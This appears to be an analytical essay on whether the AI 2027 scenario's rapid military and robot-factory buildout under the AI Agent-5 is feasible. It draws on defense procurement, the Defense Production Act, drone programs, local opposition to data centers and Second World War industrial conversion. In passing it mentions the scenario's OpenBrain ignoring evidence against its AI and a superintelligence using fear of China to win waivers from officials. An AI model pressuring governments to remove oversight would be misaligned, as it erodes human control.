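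The radars for the same ships are being finished faster than the ships. Raytheon has sped up its production, partly by using a digital copy of its factory to plan the work, and the Navy now pays to store eight finished radars that have no ship to go on. A planner in charge of both could have moved money and workers from the radar factory to the shipyards, which is the attraction of having an AI run the scenario's zones. The AI would still have to train radar technicians as welders, or build machines to do the welding.

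Steckler found similar limits among companies that make unmanned boats. Some of the electronic components for their motors come from only two or three suppliers in the world, often none of them in the United States. The boatbuilders also compete with AI data centers for engines, because Caterpillar makes the same engines for the data centers' backup generators. A rush to build data centers and weapons at the same time, as in AI 2027, would make that competition worse.

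### The fast lanes

The Pentagon has several legal ways around the slow process. One is the *other transaction agreement*, a deal exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon uses it mainly for prototypes, often with companies that don't usually sell to the military. If the companies competed for the prototype and it works, the Pentagon can order production without another competition. Its innovation unit aims to sign such agreements within two or three months. This saves time only on contracting. The agreement doesn't supply the money, and the company still has to find a factory and parts.

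*Rapid prototyping* and *rapid fielding* let a program skip much of the usual paperwork if it can finish within five years. The results have been mixed, mainly because many programs used this route for technologies that weren't ready. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs started with immature technologies, according to GAO. The F-15EX fighter reached full-rate production within five years, but it was a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1970s. Rapid fielding programs should be nearly finished when they start, yet only one of the four that entered this way has fully moved into production.

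Commanders at war can also declare an *urgent operational need*, which the Pentagon tries to meet within two years. It did this well with armored vehicles for Iraq, once the defense secretary made them a priority. It did much worse with the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. That program began with an urgent request in 2011, but the Navy didn't clear the aircraft for operations until 2019 and decided in 2024 to get rid of it.

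The Pentagon's reform strategy of November 2025 raises the idea of another route, which would combine urgent buying with rapid prototyping. It would use products already on the market to deliver complete "kill chains", meaning everything needed to find a target and strike it, within 24 months of a commander's request. The people most eager to speed up American procurement are therefore hoping for two years, even with existing products. They were planning for human engineers and contracting officers, though, and Agent-5 might do better.

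The example that best supports AI 2027's timeline is a small attack drone called LUCAS. A little-known company, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract for it in summer 2025, and American forces were flying it in combat against Iran less than a year later. Steckler reports that the company may have had as few as fifteen employees. Its engineers had copied an Iranian drone, the Shahed, so they started with a design that had already worked in thousands of attacks. An AI could do the same with many existing weapons, improving them slightly without changing how they are manufactured. I don't think the scenario means this, since Agent-5's designs are supposed to be generations ahead, but an AI in a hurry would probably start this way. It is still unclear how many drones SpektreWorks can make.

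### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents some power over private industry. Its most widely used part lets federal agencies put a priority rating on an order. The supplier must then fill that order ahead of unrated work, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client alert from the law firm Haynes Boone. Other parts let the government lend or invest money to expand production, and let competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law.

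A priority rating moves one customer's orders ahead of others but doesn't increase the factory's output. If Agent-5's missiles had priority for motors and chips, the robot factories would get fewer, unless they had ratings too. Using the Defense Production Act to let companies cooperate can also be slow. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that when President Trump invoked the act to let munitions makers work together on their shortages, the agreements had been in development for nine months. That is longer than the scenario allows between the military's decision and a million robots a month.

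The act is also weaker than it used to be. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says Congress let four of its seven original parts expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property, control prices and wages, and settle labor disputes. A president in 2028 couldn't use the act to take over a car plant whose owners refused to convert it, though owners might not refuse with trillions of dollars on offer.

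Most of what remains of the act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it for short periods, and Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to September 30, 2026. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew it for five years, but Congress instead passed another short extension in the September stopgap funding law. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities that law extended. In a draft of the law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the neighboring extensions run to December 11. As of December 5, the act therefore seems to be in force but due to lapse in less than a week unless Congress extends it again.

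Presidents have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as defense. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (October 2026) reports that the latest recipient of money under the act was a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. If a gas pipeline qualifies, a president could argue that a robot factory does too.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

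American officials have been trying to speed up procurement for decades. Steckler mentions an Army history of these efforts from 1960 to 2009, subtitled *An Elusive Goal*. The present attempt is larger than most. President Trump ordered a reform of defense buying in April 2025, and Hegseth followed in November with a strategy to carry it out. The Pentagon has abolished its joint system for approving requirements, which had a reputation for being very slow. It has also replaced its program executive offices with "portfolio acquisition executives", who each control a whole family of related weapons. In December, Congress added its own reforms, including a stronger preference for commercial products.

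The AI strategy of January 2026 went further for AI. It set up a monthly "barrier removal board" that can waive any restriction on AI adoption except those Congress has written into statute (Scharre 2026). It also gave officials seven days to justify a refusal to share data. The board is a small real-world example of the way red tape is waived in the scenario.

It is too early to tell how much faster the new system is. GAO's latest figures mostly describe programs as they stood around January 2026, two months after the strategy came out, and many of those programs began years before. GAO has recommended some of the same changes, but it found that earlier reforms had left the Pentagon about as slow as before. In a separate June report, GAO said the Pentagon often judges success by money spent rather than capability delivered.

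Steckler also sees drawbacks in the reforms. The old requirements system was slow, but companies could learn from it what the military wanted to buy. The new executives have taken over specialized work, such as contracting and cybersecurity, that several teams used to share. They also have fewer staff, because the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025. Putting one office in charge doesn't guarantee that a program will stay on schedule or within budget. The F-35 fighter has had a single program office since 2001, and it still ran more than a decade late and $250 billion over its expected cost. Agent-5 could take over much of the missing staff's work, from drafting contracts to checking whether an Army drone can communicate with a Navy ship, so this part of the overhaul might work better in the scenario than it does now.

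I'm less sure that the cuts to independent testing would save time. The Pentagon's testing office lost most of its staff and budget in 2025, and two of its former directors warned of "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most." With fewer testers, the Pentagon can approve a weapon sooner, but the weapon will still have its faults when it reaches the troops. In Vietnam, the military rushed out the M-16 rifle, and marines had to fight with a weapon that often failed.

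Rushing a program can even delay it. The Army's THAAD missile defense system got its contract in 1992 and began flight tests in 1995. It then failed tests for years, and its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The Army fielded the first system in 2008. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than Lockheed's engineers did, so it might need less testing, but officials would have only the superintelligence's own estimate of how much less.

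### Replicator

The closest precedent for AI 2027's arms race was Replicator, a program the Biden administration launched in August 2023. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems for land, sea and air within 18 to 24 months, meant mainly to counter China's advantage in numbers. The program had the support of the Pentagon's leaders, was aimed at a rival they feared, and didn't depend on any new invention.

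By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, an existing weapon that had performed poorly in Ukraine. A Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who had worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a large part of the reason. Hicks had chosen not to ask for a separate budget, hoping to avoid a new bureaucracy, so the money came through the armed services, which insisted on using their existing types of contract. A committee of the services picked the drones, and some of the officers on it may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Responsibility for the Switchblade was then split between two offices, one for the aircraft and one for the munition it carried. The drone also wasn't ready for the heavy jamming in Ukraine because early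 testing had been limited.

A superintelligent AI would have solved few of these problems by designing weapons, but it might have solved most of them by advising Hicks. It could have told her in the first week that the money would be subject to the services' rules and that two offices would end up in charge of the same drone. In AI 2027, nearly every senior official has such an adviser and listens to it. So Replicator seems to me fairly weak evidence that bureaucracy would hold back Agent-5.

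It is stronger evidence about industry. Steckler blames the low output partly on the weakness of American manufacturing, which money and good advice can't fix in a few months. Chinese drones make up about 90 percent of the American commercial market, and American manufacturers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules limit Chinese components in weapons. That sounds like an exaggeration, though wages alone differ by a factor of about ten between American and Ukrainian drone workers. In an arms race against China, the United States would be trying to outproduce the country that makes many of its parts.

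### Drone orders since Replicator

The Trump administration started again in December 2025 with Drone Dominance, a program with a budget of about $1 billion. Military operators fly competing drones in a series of contests called Gauntlets, and the best performers get the largest orders. The target, according to Scharre, is 340,000 drones by 2027, or about $3,000 per drone. The Army has a separate goal of at least a million drones by 2028.

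The contests have been quick. The first ended in March 2026, with a Ukrainian drone in first place. In June, 49 companies brought 79 models to the qualifier for the second, and by then the program had received its first order (Alaska Native News, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, 2026). For a November trial of reusable bomber drones, one American company built a prototype in two and a half weeks (Shephard, *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*). Six of the eight competitors in that trial were Ukrainian.

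Deliveries have been slower. The Pentagon wanted thousands of drones from the eleven companies on the first contest's leaderboard, but component shortages delayed them (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). If companies can build a prototype in weeks but then wait months for motors or batteries, an AI that designs better drones won't speed up deliveries much unless it can design them around parts the companies already have.

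After the second contest, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Military Times, 2026) reports orders of 14,000 and 8,000 for the two leading companies. The Pentagon does not have these drones yet, and all 60,000 would be about 18 percent of the target. Ukraine makes about four million drones a year with a tiny fraction of America's wealth. It uses cheap labor and Chinese parts, and it is fighting an enemy army on its own territory.

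The Pentagon's announcements can overstate its progress. In November 2026 it said it had delivered more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 24,000 defenses against drones, about 1,300 attack drones, and just over 100 unmanned boats and underwater vessels. Even so, the total is well above Replicator's, and the Pentagon reached it in a single year.

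The Pentagon has also dealt with one of Replicator's faults. In July it combined its innovation unit, autonomous warfare group and counter-drone task force into a single office for unmanned systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. The Pentagon says it has invested more than $6 billion in unmanned systems over the past year.

Funding is now the biggest uncertainty. The administration asked for $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance in fiscal 2027, more than fifty times the program's original budget. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that it put the request in a separate party-line budget bill. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, and in early December the White House budget director acknowledged that the bill would probably not pass. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR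 Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reports that the stopgap will probably continue into March 2027, with exceptions for some urgent programs. Without an exception, its ban on faster production would apply to drones too.

The last Drone Dominance contest is due to finish in fall 2027, at about the time when OpenBrain starts running Agent-5 in the scenario.

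## Whether governments, companies and the public would allow AI-run factory zones

Even with a signed weapons contract, Agent-5 would need somewhere to build. In AI 2027 this building happens in special economic zones, which the scenario creates in a single sentence. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025) pressed Kokotajlo on this, saying that a superintelligence might know how to make robot plumbers, but land and supply chains are "still in the hands of people like you and me". Douthat, who had written about zoning, bet that it would take five to ten years to go from the finished design to large numbers of factories.

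Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected the work to go much faster. He imagined superintelligences telling a president that they could transform the economy in one year if he did what they asked, or in ten if he left the regulations in place. He was only illustrating the choice, but on those numbers a fast buildout depends heavily on the government waiving regulations.

### Who could say no

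The zones would need at least seven kinds of consent. The last column roughly estimates how long each refusal could stand under current American law.

| What the zones need | Who could refuse | How long the refusal could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Empty land | Private owners, or the agency that manages federal land | Weeks, if Congress has authorized the project |
| Federal permits | Agencies and courts | Years, or weeks if Congress grants an exemption |
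| State and local permits | Governors, councils and voters | Until the next election or longer, unless federal law overrides them |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators and state regulators | Often years for a grid connection, less if the zone has its own generators |
| Money | Investors | As long as they like, though others can take their place |
| Workers | Individuals and unions | Anyone can quit at once, but a court can suspend some strikes for 80 days |
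| Existing factories | Their owners | Indefinitely, unless they sell or Congress allows seizure |

Empty land is probably the easiest to get. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Alexander told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the zones would be in places with few inhabitants, such as deserts, with workers bused in. The federal government owns about 80 percent of Nevada, so it could open a zone there without asking a private owner. Elsewhere, a 1931 law lets it take land for an authorized purpose as soon as it deposits its own estimate of the price, and the owner can dispute the amount later.

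But the scenario also relies on converting existing factories, and those aren't in deserts. A car plant in Ohio comes with neighbors, a union and a town council. Agent-5 would often have to choose between a site where few people can object and one that already has a factory.

Most factory owners would probably sell for enough money. In April 2025 Alexander pointed out that OpenAI was already worth more than all the American carmakers except Tesla combined. Owners who kept their plants might not mind an AI planning production, since contract manufacturers already follow their customers' designs and schedules. But if an owner refused, the president would have trouble seizing the plant. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. The Defense Production Act no longer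 authorizes the president to seize plants.

Individual workers seem likely to accept instructions from an AI. Warehouse workers and Uber drivers already take many of their instructions from software, for far less than the zones would pay. Unions seem less likely to agree. The United Auto Workers' contracts with General Motors, Ford and Stellantis expire on April 30, 2028, shortly before the military in AI 2027 asks for its buildup. Autoworkers would be bargaining just as somebody proposed converting their plants to make robots that could replace them. If a strike threatened national health or safety, the president could ask a court to suspend it for 80 days, nearly half of the scenario's six months. Very large payouts might settle the dispute sooner.

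AI 2027 doesn't say how much electricity the zones need. A car plant uses very roughly one megawatt-hour per car. At that rate, assembling a million robots a month would take about 1.4 gigawatts. Making the parts and building new factories would add a lot to that, but the zones might still use less power than the AI that runs them. One data center campus planned for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, Wisconsin, would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

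Companies that can't wait for a grid connection can bring their own generators, as Elon Musk's xAI did in Memphis. It was running gas turbines in 2024, but the county didn't issue a permit for any of them until July 2025. Local groups failed to stop the data center, but Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national movement against data centers to that dispute.

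### Fear of China as a reason to agree

The AI Futures Project answers these objections mainly by pointing to competition with China. Alexander expects officials in both Washington and Beijing to see that whichever country put superintelligence to work first would gain a big lead. Kokotajlo told Douthat that if one country kept its superintelligence confined while the other deployed it freely, the second would have complete technological dominance after about a year. When Douthat asked about protesters outside the zones whose jobs the robots were about to take, Kokotajlo guessed that governments would go ahead anyway, partly for the wealth and partly because of the race. Alexander concedes that without a race, the AIs would more or less sit in their data centers until somebody gave them permission.

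AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals have been slow to buy official AI tools, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. By the same reasoning, if most American counties refused consent, Agent-5 could build in the few that wanted the money. This seems right about land and local permits, but Agent-5 couldn't bypass Congress or the only supplier of an essential part this way. The essay also accepts that robots and factory conversions face more barriers than software. Opening a factory requires approvals that a doctor using a chatbot doesn't need.

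American chip factories are a useful test because rivalry with China was one of the main arguments for them. Members of both parties proposed subsidies in June 2020. Congress provided the money in August 2022, and in October 2024 it exempted many of the projects from federal environmental review. By then, several companies had been building for years. Rivalry did lead Congress to relax regulation, but it took more than four years. A general worry about falling behind doesn't seem to produce waivers in six months, but Agent-5's warning would be far more frightening, and Congress might respond as quickly as it did after September 11.

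In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander himself calls regulation "a very strong argument" for a slow spread of AI through the economy. He puts a 25 percent chance on AI doing half of office jobs within three years of being able to do 90 percent of them, and a 50 percent chance on it doing so within ten. A few factory zones could open much sooner than AI could spread through every office, and he thinks a superintelligence could organize much of its own adoption. Still, he told Patel he saw only about a 20 percent chance of events moving as fast as in AI 2027.

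### Cowen's bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen expects a much slower change. In a 2024 conversation with Patel, he estimated AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. That growth would transform the world over several decades, but people would barely notice it in any one year. One of his reasons is that government, health care, education and nonprofits make up about half of the American economy, and he thinks AI will take around thirty years to replace the parts that use it badly.

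His other reason is that when intelligence becomes plentiful, whatever is still scarce matters more. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes his candidates, which include energy, regulation, human stupidity and "institutional sluggishness". Most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, he told Patel, even though the intelligence needed to supply it isn't scarce.

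The sectors that are slow to adopt AI have little bearing on the zones. A few counties in Nevada could fill up with robot factories even if universities didn't use AI for thirty years. The scarcity argument is a more serious problem for AI 2027, because a factory needs land, power, permits, parts and workers all at once. If a zone needed six approvals, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being granted within six months, the chance of getting all six in time would be about 26 percent.

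The six probably aren't independent, though. A convincing warning about China would make them all more likely, and a scandal about Agent-5 would make them all less likely. Cowen and the AI Futures Project disagree in large part because he expects many separate obstacles, while they expect one fear to remove most of them.

### Earlier zones and fast permits

China's special economic zones show how fast a place can grow after a government relaxes its ordinary rules. Beijing formally approved a zone in Shenzhen, a mostly rural area next to Hong Kong, in August 1980. According to the World Bank economist Douglas Zeng, Shenzhen's economy grew by 58 percent a year from 1980 to 1984, doubling about every 18 months. That isn't far from the one-year doubling time in AI 2027, and Shenzhen grew that fast with human planners. But it started from almost nothing, and its yearly output in 1985 was still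 only about 4 billion yuan, or $1.3 billion. It took about two decades to become one of the world's main centers of electronics manufacturing.

Three other zones opened under similar rules at about the same time. Zhuhai grew by 32 percent a year, Xiamen by 13 percent and Shantou by 9 percent, slightly slower than China as a whole. Shenzhen had the advantage of bordering Hong Kong, whose manufacturers brought in money, machines and foreign customers. Even after the decree, conservatives in the Communist Party criticized the zones until Deng Xiaoping visited Shenzhen in 1984 and endorsed them. China has since become much faster at opening factories. Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai plant and built its first cars there in 2019, with a lot of help from the city government.

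The United States has tried something similar. In July 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced a $10 billion screen factory in Wisconsin that would employ up to 13,000 people. By September the state had created a special manufacturing zone, offered about $3 billion in incentives, and exempted the project from a state environmental impact statement and some wetland permits. An American state can evidently waive its rules within two months if it expects enough money. But Foxconn never built the factory it had promised, and in 2021 it cut the plan to $672 million and 1,454 jobs. The waivers couldn't make the factory a good investment, though Agent-5's factories would presumably have a better product to make.

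The federal government has also been trying to speed up its permits. Full environmental impact statements took an average of about four and a half years in the 2010s, and Congress set a two-year limit in 2023. In July 2025 President Trump ordered faster reviews for large data center projects, directing agencies to exempt more of them from environmental review and to offer federal land, according to Mondaq's *Environmental Permitting For AI Data Centers*. The Interior Department went further for energy and mining, and in May 2025 it approved a uranium mine in Utah after a review of about two weeks. But a large site also needs state permits for air, water and waste, and local approval for zoning, construction and noise.

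The closest American precedent for "zero red tape" is a 2005 law that let the secretary of homeland security waive any law that would delay barriers on the Mexican border. Opponents could sue only on constitutional grounds. In April 2008 the secretary waived more than 30 laws to finish about 470 miles of barriers. A frightened Congress might pass a similar law for robot factories within weeks, and a president could then open zones on federal desert almost immediately. But the owners and unions of the car plants could still hold out for better terms.

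Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that fear makes governments generally more capable. He is criticizing a different scenario, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, but his argument also applies here. He says a state's capacity is specific to particular tasks. China is good at financing infrastructure, directing companies, and allocating land and power. The United States has stronger courts and capital markets but is much less able to direct companies and construction quickly, because Congress, judges, states and private owners can all get in the way.

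If Friedman is right, the zones would suit China much better than the United States. The Chinese state owns urban land and local officials compete to host factories, so the most important refusal would have to come from national leaders. In the United States, Agent-5 could do some of the work that agencies lack the staff for, such as planning and processing permits. But Friedman's objection to relying on outside experts would also apply to Agent-5, since such help reduces what an agency needs to know without giving it legal authority.

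American agencies can also work against each other. In September 2025 immigration officers detained about 475 people, many of them South Korean specialists, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. The raid stopped work on the kind of factory the federal government wanted foreign companies to build, and Hyundai expected a delay of at least two to three months. As with Replicator, a superintelligent adviser might have prevented the mistake.

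### Who refused in 2026

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. By the company's own count, reported by Fortune in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. So a state can restrict an AI product quickly after a frightening mistake, even if its average record is good. But keeping Waymo off freeways gave no rival army an advantage, so we can't infer from this case what California would do if it feared an attack. The restriction was also narrow, and Waymo kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

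Companies sometimes refuse as well. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after disappointing alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It announced a later model in November, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI gave up a release despite heavy commercial pressure, which is more than OpenBrain does when it finds evidence against Agent-4. OpenAI could do so because its tests revealed a problem, but OpenBrain's managers in 2028 would have no such result to act on.

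The leaders of the largest AI companies have asked for a slower pace. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed letting the government block risky training, as well as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios's *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". These executives would have a lot of influence over a decision to open AI-run zones, and they are more worried than OpenBrain's leaders in the scenario. But they want rules that bind everyone, probably because each fears losing ground by slowing down alone, and an AI that warned about China would be appealing to the same fear.

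Voters have been less accepting. Cowen told Patel in 2024 that opposition would grow once AI started to change what the world looks like, and that he couldn't predict the outcome. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. One campaign group told Mother Jones that the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. President Trump had said that communities that reject data centers would become "backwards and poor". Texas, which has plenty of empty land, elected a governor who wants an immediate moratorium on data centers, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

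Data center construction has continued despite local bans. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), expects it to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. Many of the November measures only cap a site's power, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved limits on future projects by about two to one, but too late to affect the city's own data center (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*).

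The federal government could try to override the local limits. Colton Overcash (2026), in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, argues that the president already has the legal tools to overrule state moratoriums and only needs to use them. Overcash supports the president on this issue and was still urging him to act a week after the vote. Fear of a Chinese attack would give a president a much better excuse to overrule the states.

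Robot factories might be more popular than data centers because they would offer many well-paid jobs, at least for a while, or less popular because they would make the machines that take other people's jobs. Either way, some of the new local rules could apply to them. In Janesville, Wisconsin, one of the November measures requires voter approval for any project costing more than $450 million on undeveloped parts of a former General Motors site. It evidently passed, since the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota.

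Opponents can organize before a company files any plans. Fortune (2026) describes a report in which a rumor of a data center was enough to start a local campaign. But most Americans couldn't vote on the zones until November 7, 2028, and the president and Congress they elected would take office in January 2029, just after the zones' output reached a million robots a month.

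## How the United States converted its industry in the Second World War

AI 2027 expects the zones to convert industry about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War. The American conversion had some conditions in its favor. From December 1941 the country had a frightened public, money for almost anything that might help to win, and the power to stop companies from making civilian goods. Even so, American industry took four years to go from about 6,000 military aircraft a year to about 96,000.

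### Rearmament before Pearl Harbor

The buildup began long before the United States entered the war. In November 1938, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts, President Roosevelt told his advisers that he wanted a much larger Army Air Corps. It seemed doubtful that Congress would pay for the factories, but Britain and France were desperate for planes and paid for many of them. They ordered more than 1,500 American aircraft between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, and by the fall of 1940 Britain, which had taken over the French orders, planned to buy more than 14,000. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history, estimates that this foreign money brought the American peak forward by as much as a year. The floor space of American airframe, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years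 later. (An airframe is the body of a plane, without its engines and propellers.)

In May 1940, as Germany invaded France, Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. The Army and Navy had no detailed plan for them. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, William Knudsen, the General Motors president who had come to Washington to run production, kept asking "How many pieces do you want?" while the two services agreed on an arbitrary split of 36,500 for the Army and 13,500 for the Navy.

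Contracts then stalled because manufacturers refused to sign after Congress lowered the limit on aircraft profits in June from 12 to 8 percent of cost. They also wanted to write off new plants against tax in five years instead of sixteen to twenty, because they expected to own many useless factories if the emergency ended early. Seven weeks after Congress had provided money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. Congress gave the companies most of what they wanted in October. Fear of Germany had not been enough to make private owners sign on terms they disliked, even though France had fallen in the meantime.

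Even with better terms, many companies and banks wouldn't take the risk, so the government built most of the new capacity itself. Its Defense Plant Corporation built and equipped factories, kept ownership and leased them to manufacturers, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Between 1940 and 1945 the government supplied 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

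When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, none of the new combat-plane factories authorized since June 1940 had delivered a plane, and none would reach full production before 1943. Production through the first year of the war relied on extensions to the old aircraft plants. The economic historian Alexander Field (2025) notes in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that, by the time of the attack, barely 5 percent of the defense spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place, and factories had finished only one in twelve of the aircraft. The enormous growth of 1942 came after three years of foreign orders and eighteen months of construction. Agent-5 would not have that head start, except for any robot plants companies build for their own reasons before 2028.

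### From cars to weapons

American companies made almost 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941. In 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther had proposed using spare capacity in the car plants to make 500 planes a day. The carmakers answered that their tools were wrong for the job, and they were also enjoying their best sales in years. *Debate; Reuther Plan*, a wartime article, blames much of the delay on the Army and Navy, which hadn't ordered enough weapons before Pearl Harbor to force a wholesale conversion.

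The government ended the argument in early 1942 by freezing sales of new cars in January, creating a War Production Board to direct industry, and stopping civilian car production in February. The country made only 139 passenger cars in 1943. A speaker in the 1942 government publication *Converting Industry* warned that many plants would have to convert or quit. The government rarely needed to seize a factory because it could take away the factory's other business. AI 2027 mentions no such ban. Without one, Agent-5 would presumably have to outbid car buyers for the use of factories.

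These are the approximate yearly totals. A ship's deadweight tonnage is the weight of cargo, fuel and stores it can carry.

| Year | Military aircraft | Tanks | Merchant ships (million deadweight tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | 330 | 0.6 |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 4,100 | 1.1 |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 25,000 | 8.1 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 29,500 | 19.2 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 17,600 | 16.3 |

The number of aircraft built doubled every year on average, and the planes got bigger. By weight, output in 1944 was 45 times that of 1940, a yearly production multiplier of about 2.6. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) gives 2.8 for American fighters alone. Tank output started from almost nothing, grew twelvefold and then sixfold, and fell in 1944 because the Army needed fewer tanks. Shipyards increased output sevenfold in 1942, mostly by building Liberty ships, plain freighters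 with old-fashioned steam engines, simple enough for new yards and inexperienced workers to build.

Different shortages held back aircraft makers at different times. From 1940 to 1942 they lacked machine tools, the lathes, presses and milling machines used to make parts. The Martin company's bomber plant at Omaha was due to have all its machine tools by January 1942 but had only half. The next shortage was aluminum. In March 1942 Robert Lovett, the War Department's official for air matters, told the White House that Ford could double its daily output of one model of aircraft engine if it could get enough aluminum. Some companies hoarded the metal while others went without.

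The Controlled Materials Plan, which took effect in the second quarter of 1943, dealt with the hoarding. Every three months the War Production Board divided the expected supply of steel, copper and aluminum among the Army, the Navy, the shipping authorities and a few other claimants. Each passed its share to its main contractors, who passed part of theirs to suppliers. A company now needed an allotment to order metal, even if an officer had called the order urgent, and total allotments could not exceed the available supply.

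Managers were scarce throughout. The five leading airframe companies had an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later, according to *The Production Record*, the official history's chapter on output. An AI could relieve this shortage more easily than the others, since it could run a copy of itself to manage each workshop, but it would help much less with a shortage of machine tools such as lathes.

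Building factories took less time than getting them to work properly. By the end of 1942 the aircraft industry had enough buildings, or would soon have them, and by late 1943 the country had more munitions plants than it could use. But deliveries were still usually late, and in December 1942 the big new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at a fifth of capacity or less.

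### Willow Run

The best-known factory of the war was Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, about 30 miles west of Detroit. At first the Army wanted Ford to make only parts there, 100 sets a month for the B-24 four-engine bomber, which other companies would assemble in Texas and Oklahoma. A *Chronology* of the plant dates the letter of intent to February 21, 1941, and the groundbreaking to April 18. In May Roosevelt accepted a program of 500 heavy bombers a month, and the planned factory roughly tripled in size. It was now supposed to make 150 sets of parts and 200 finished bombers a month.

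Ford completed its first B-24 on September 10, 1942, almost 17 months after breaking ground. Willow Run then missed its schedules so often that a Senate committee under Harry Truman began investigating it in February 1943. That August, the Army Air Forces confronted Ford about the delays. The plant reached one bomber an hour in March 1944 according to the chronology, or in April according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, which reports 453 planes in 468 working hours. Reaching that rate took about three years from groundbreaking, half of them after the first plane was finished.

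| Cause of delay | Management or physical? |
|---|---|
| Tooling | Mostly physical, made worse by Ford's choice of tools that were hard to alter |
| Design changes | Partly management, partly unavoidable in a war |
| Tripling the plant after work had begun | Management, on the government's side |
| Housing | Management at first, then the time needed to build homes |
| Labor turnover | Mostly management, though the draft also took workers |
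| Doing too much of the work in one plant | Management |

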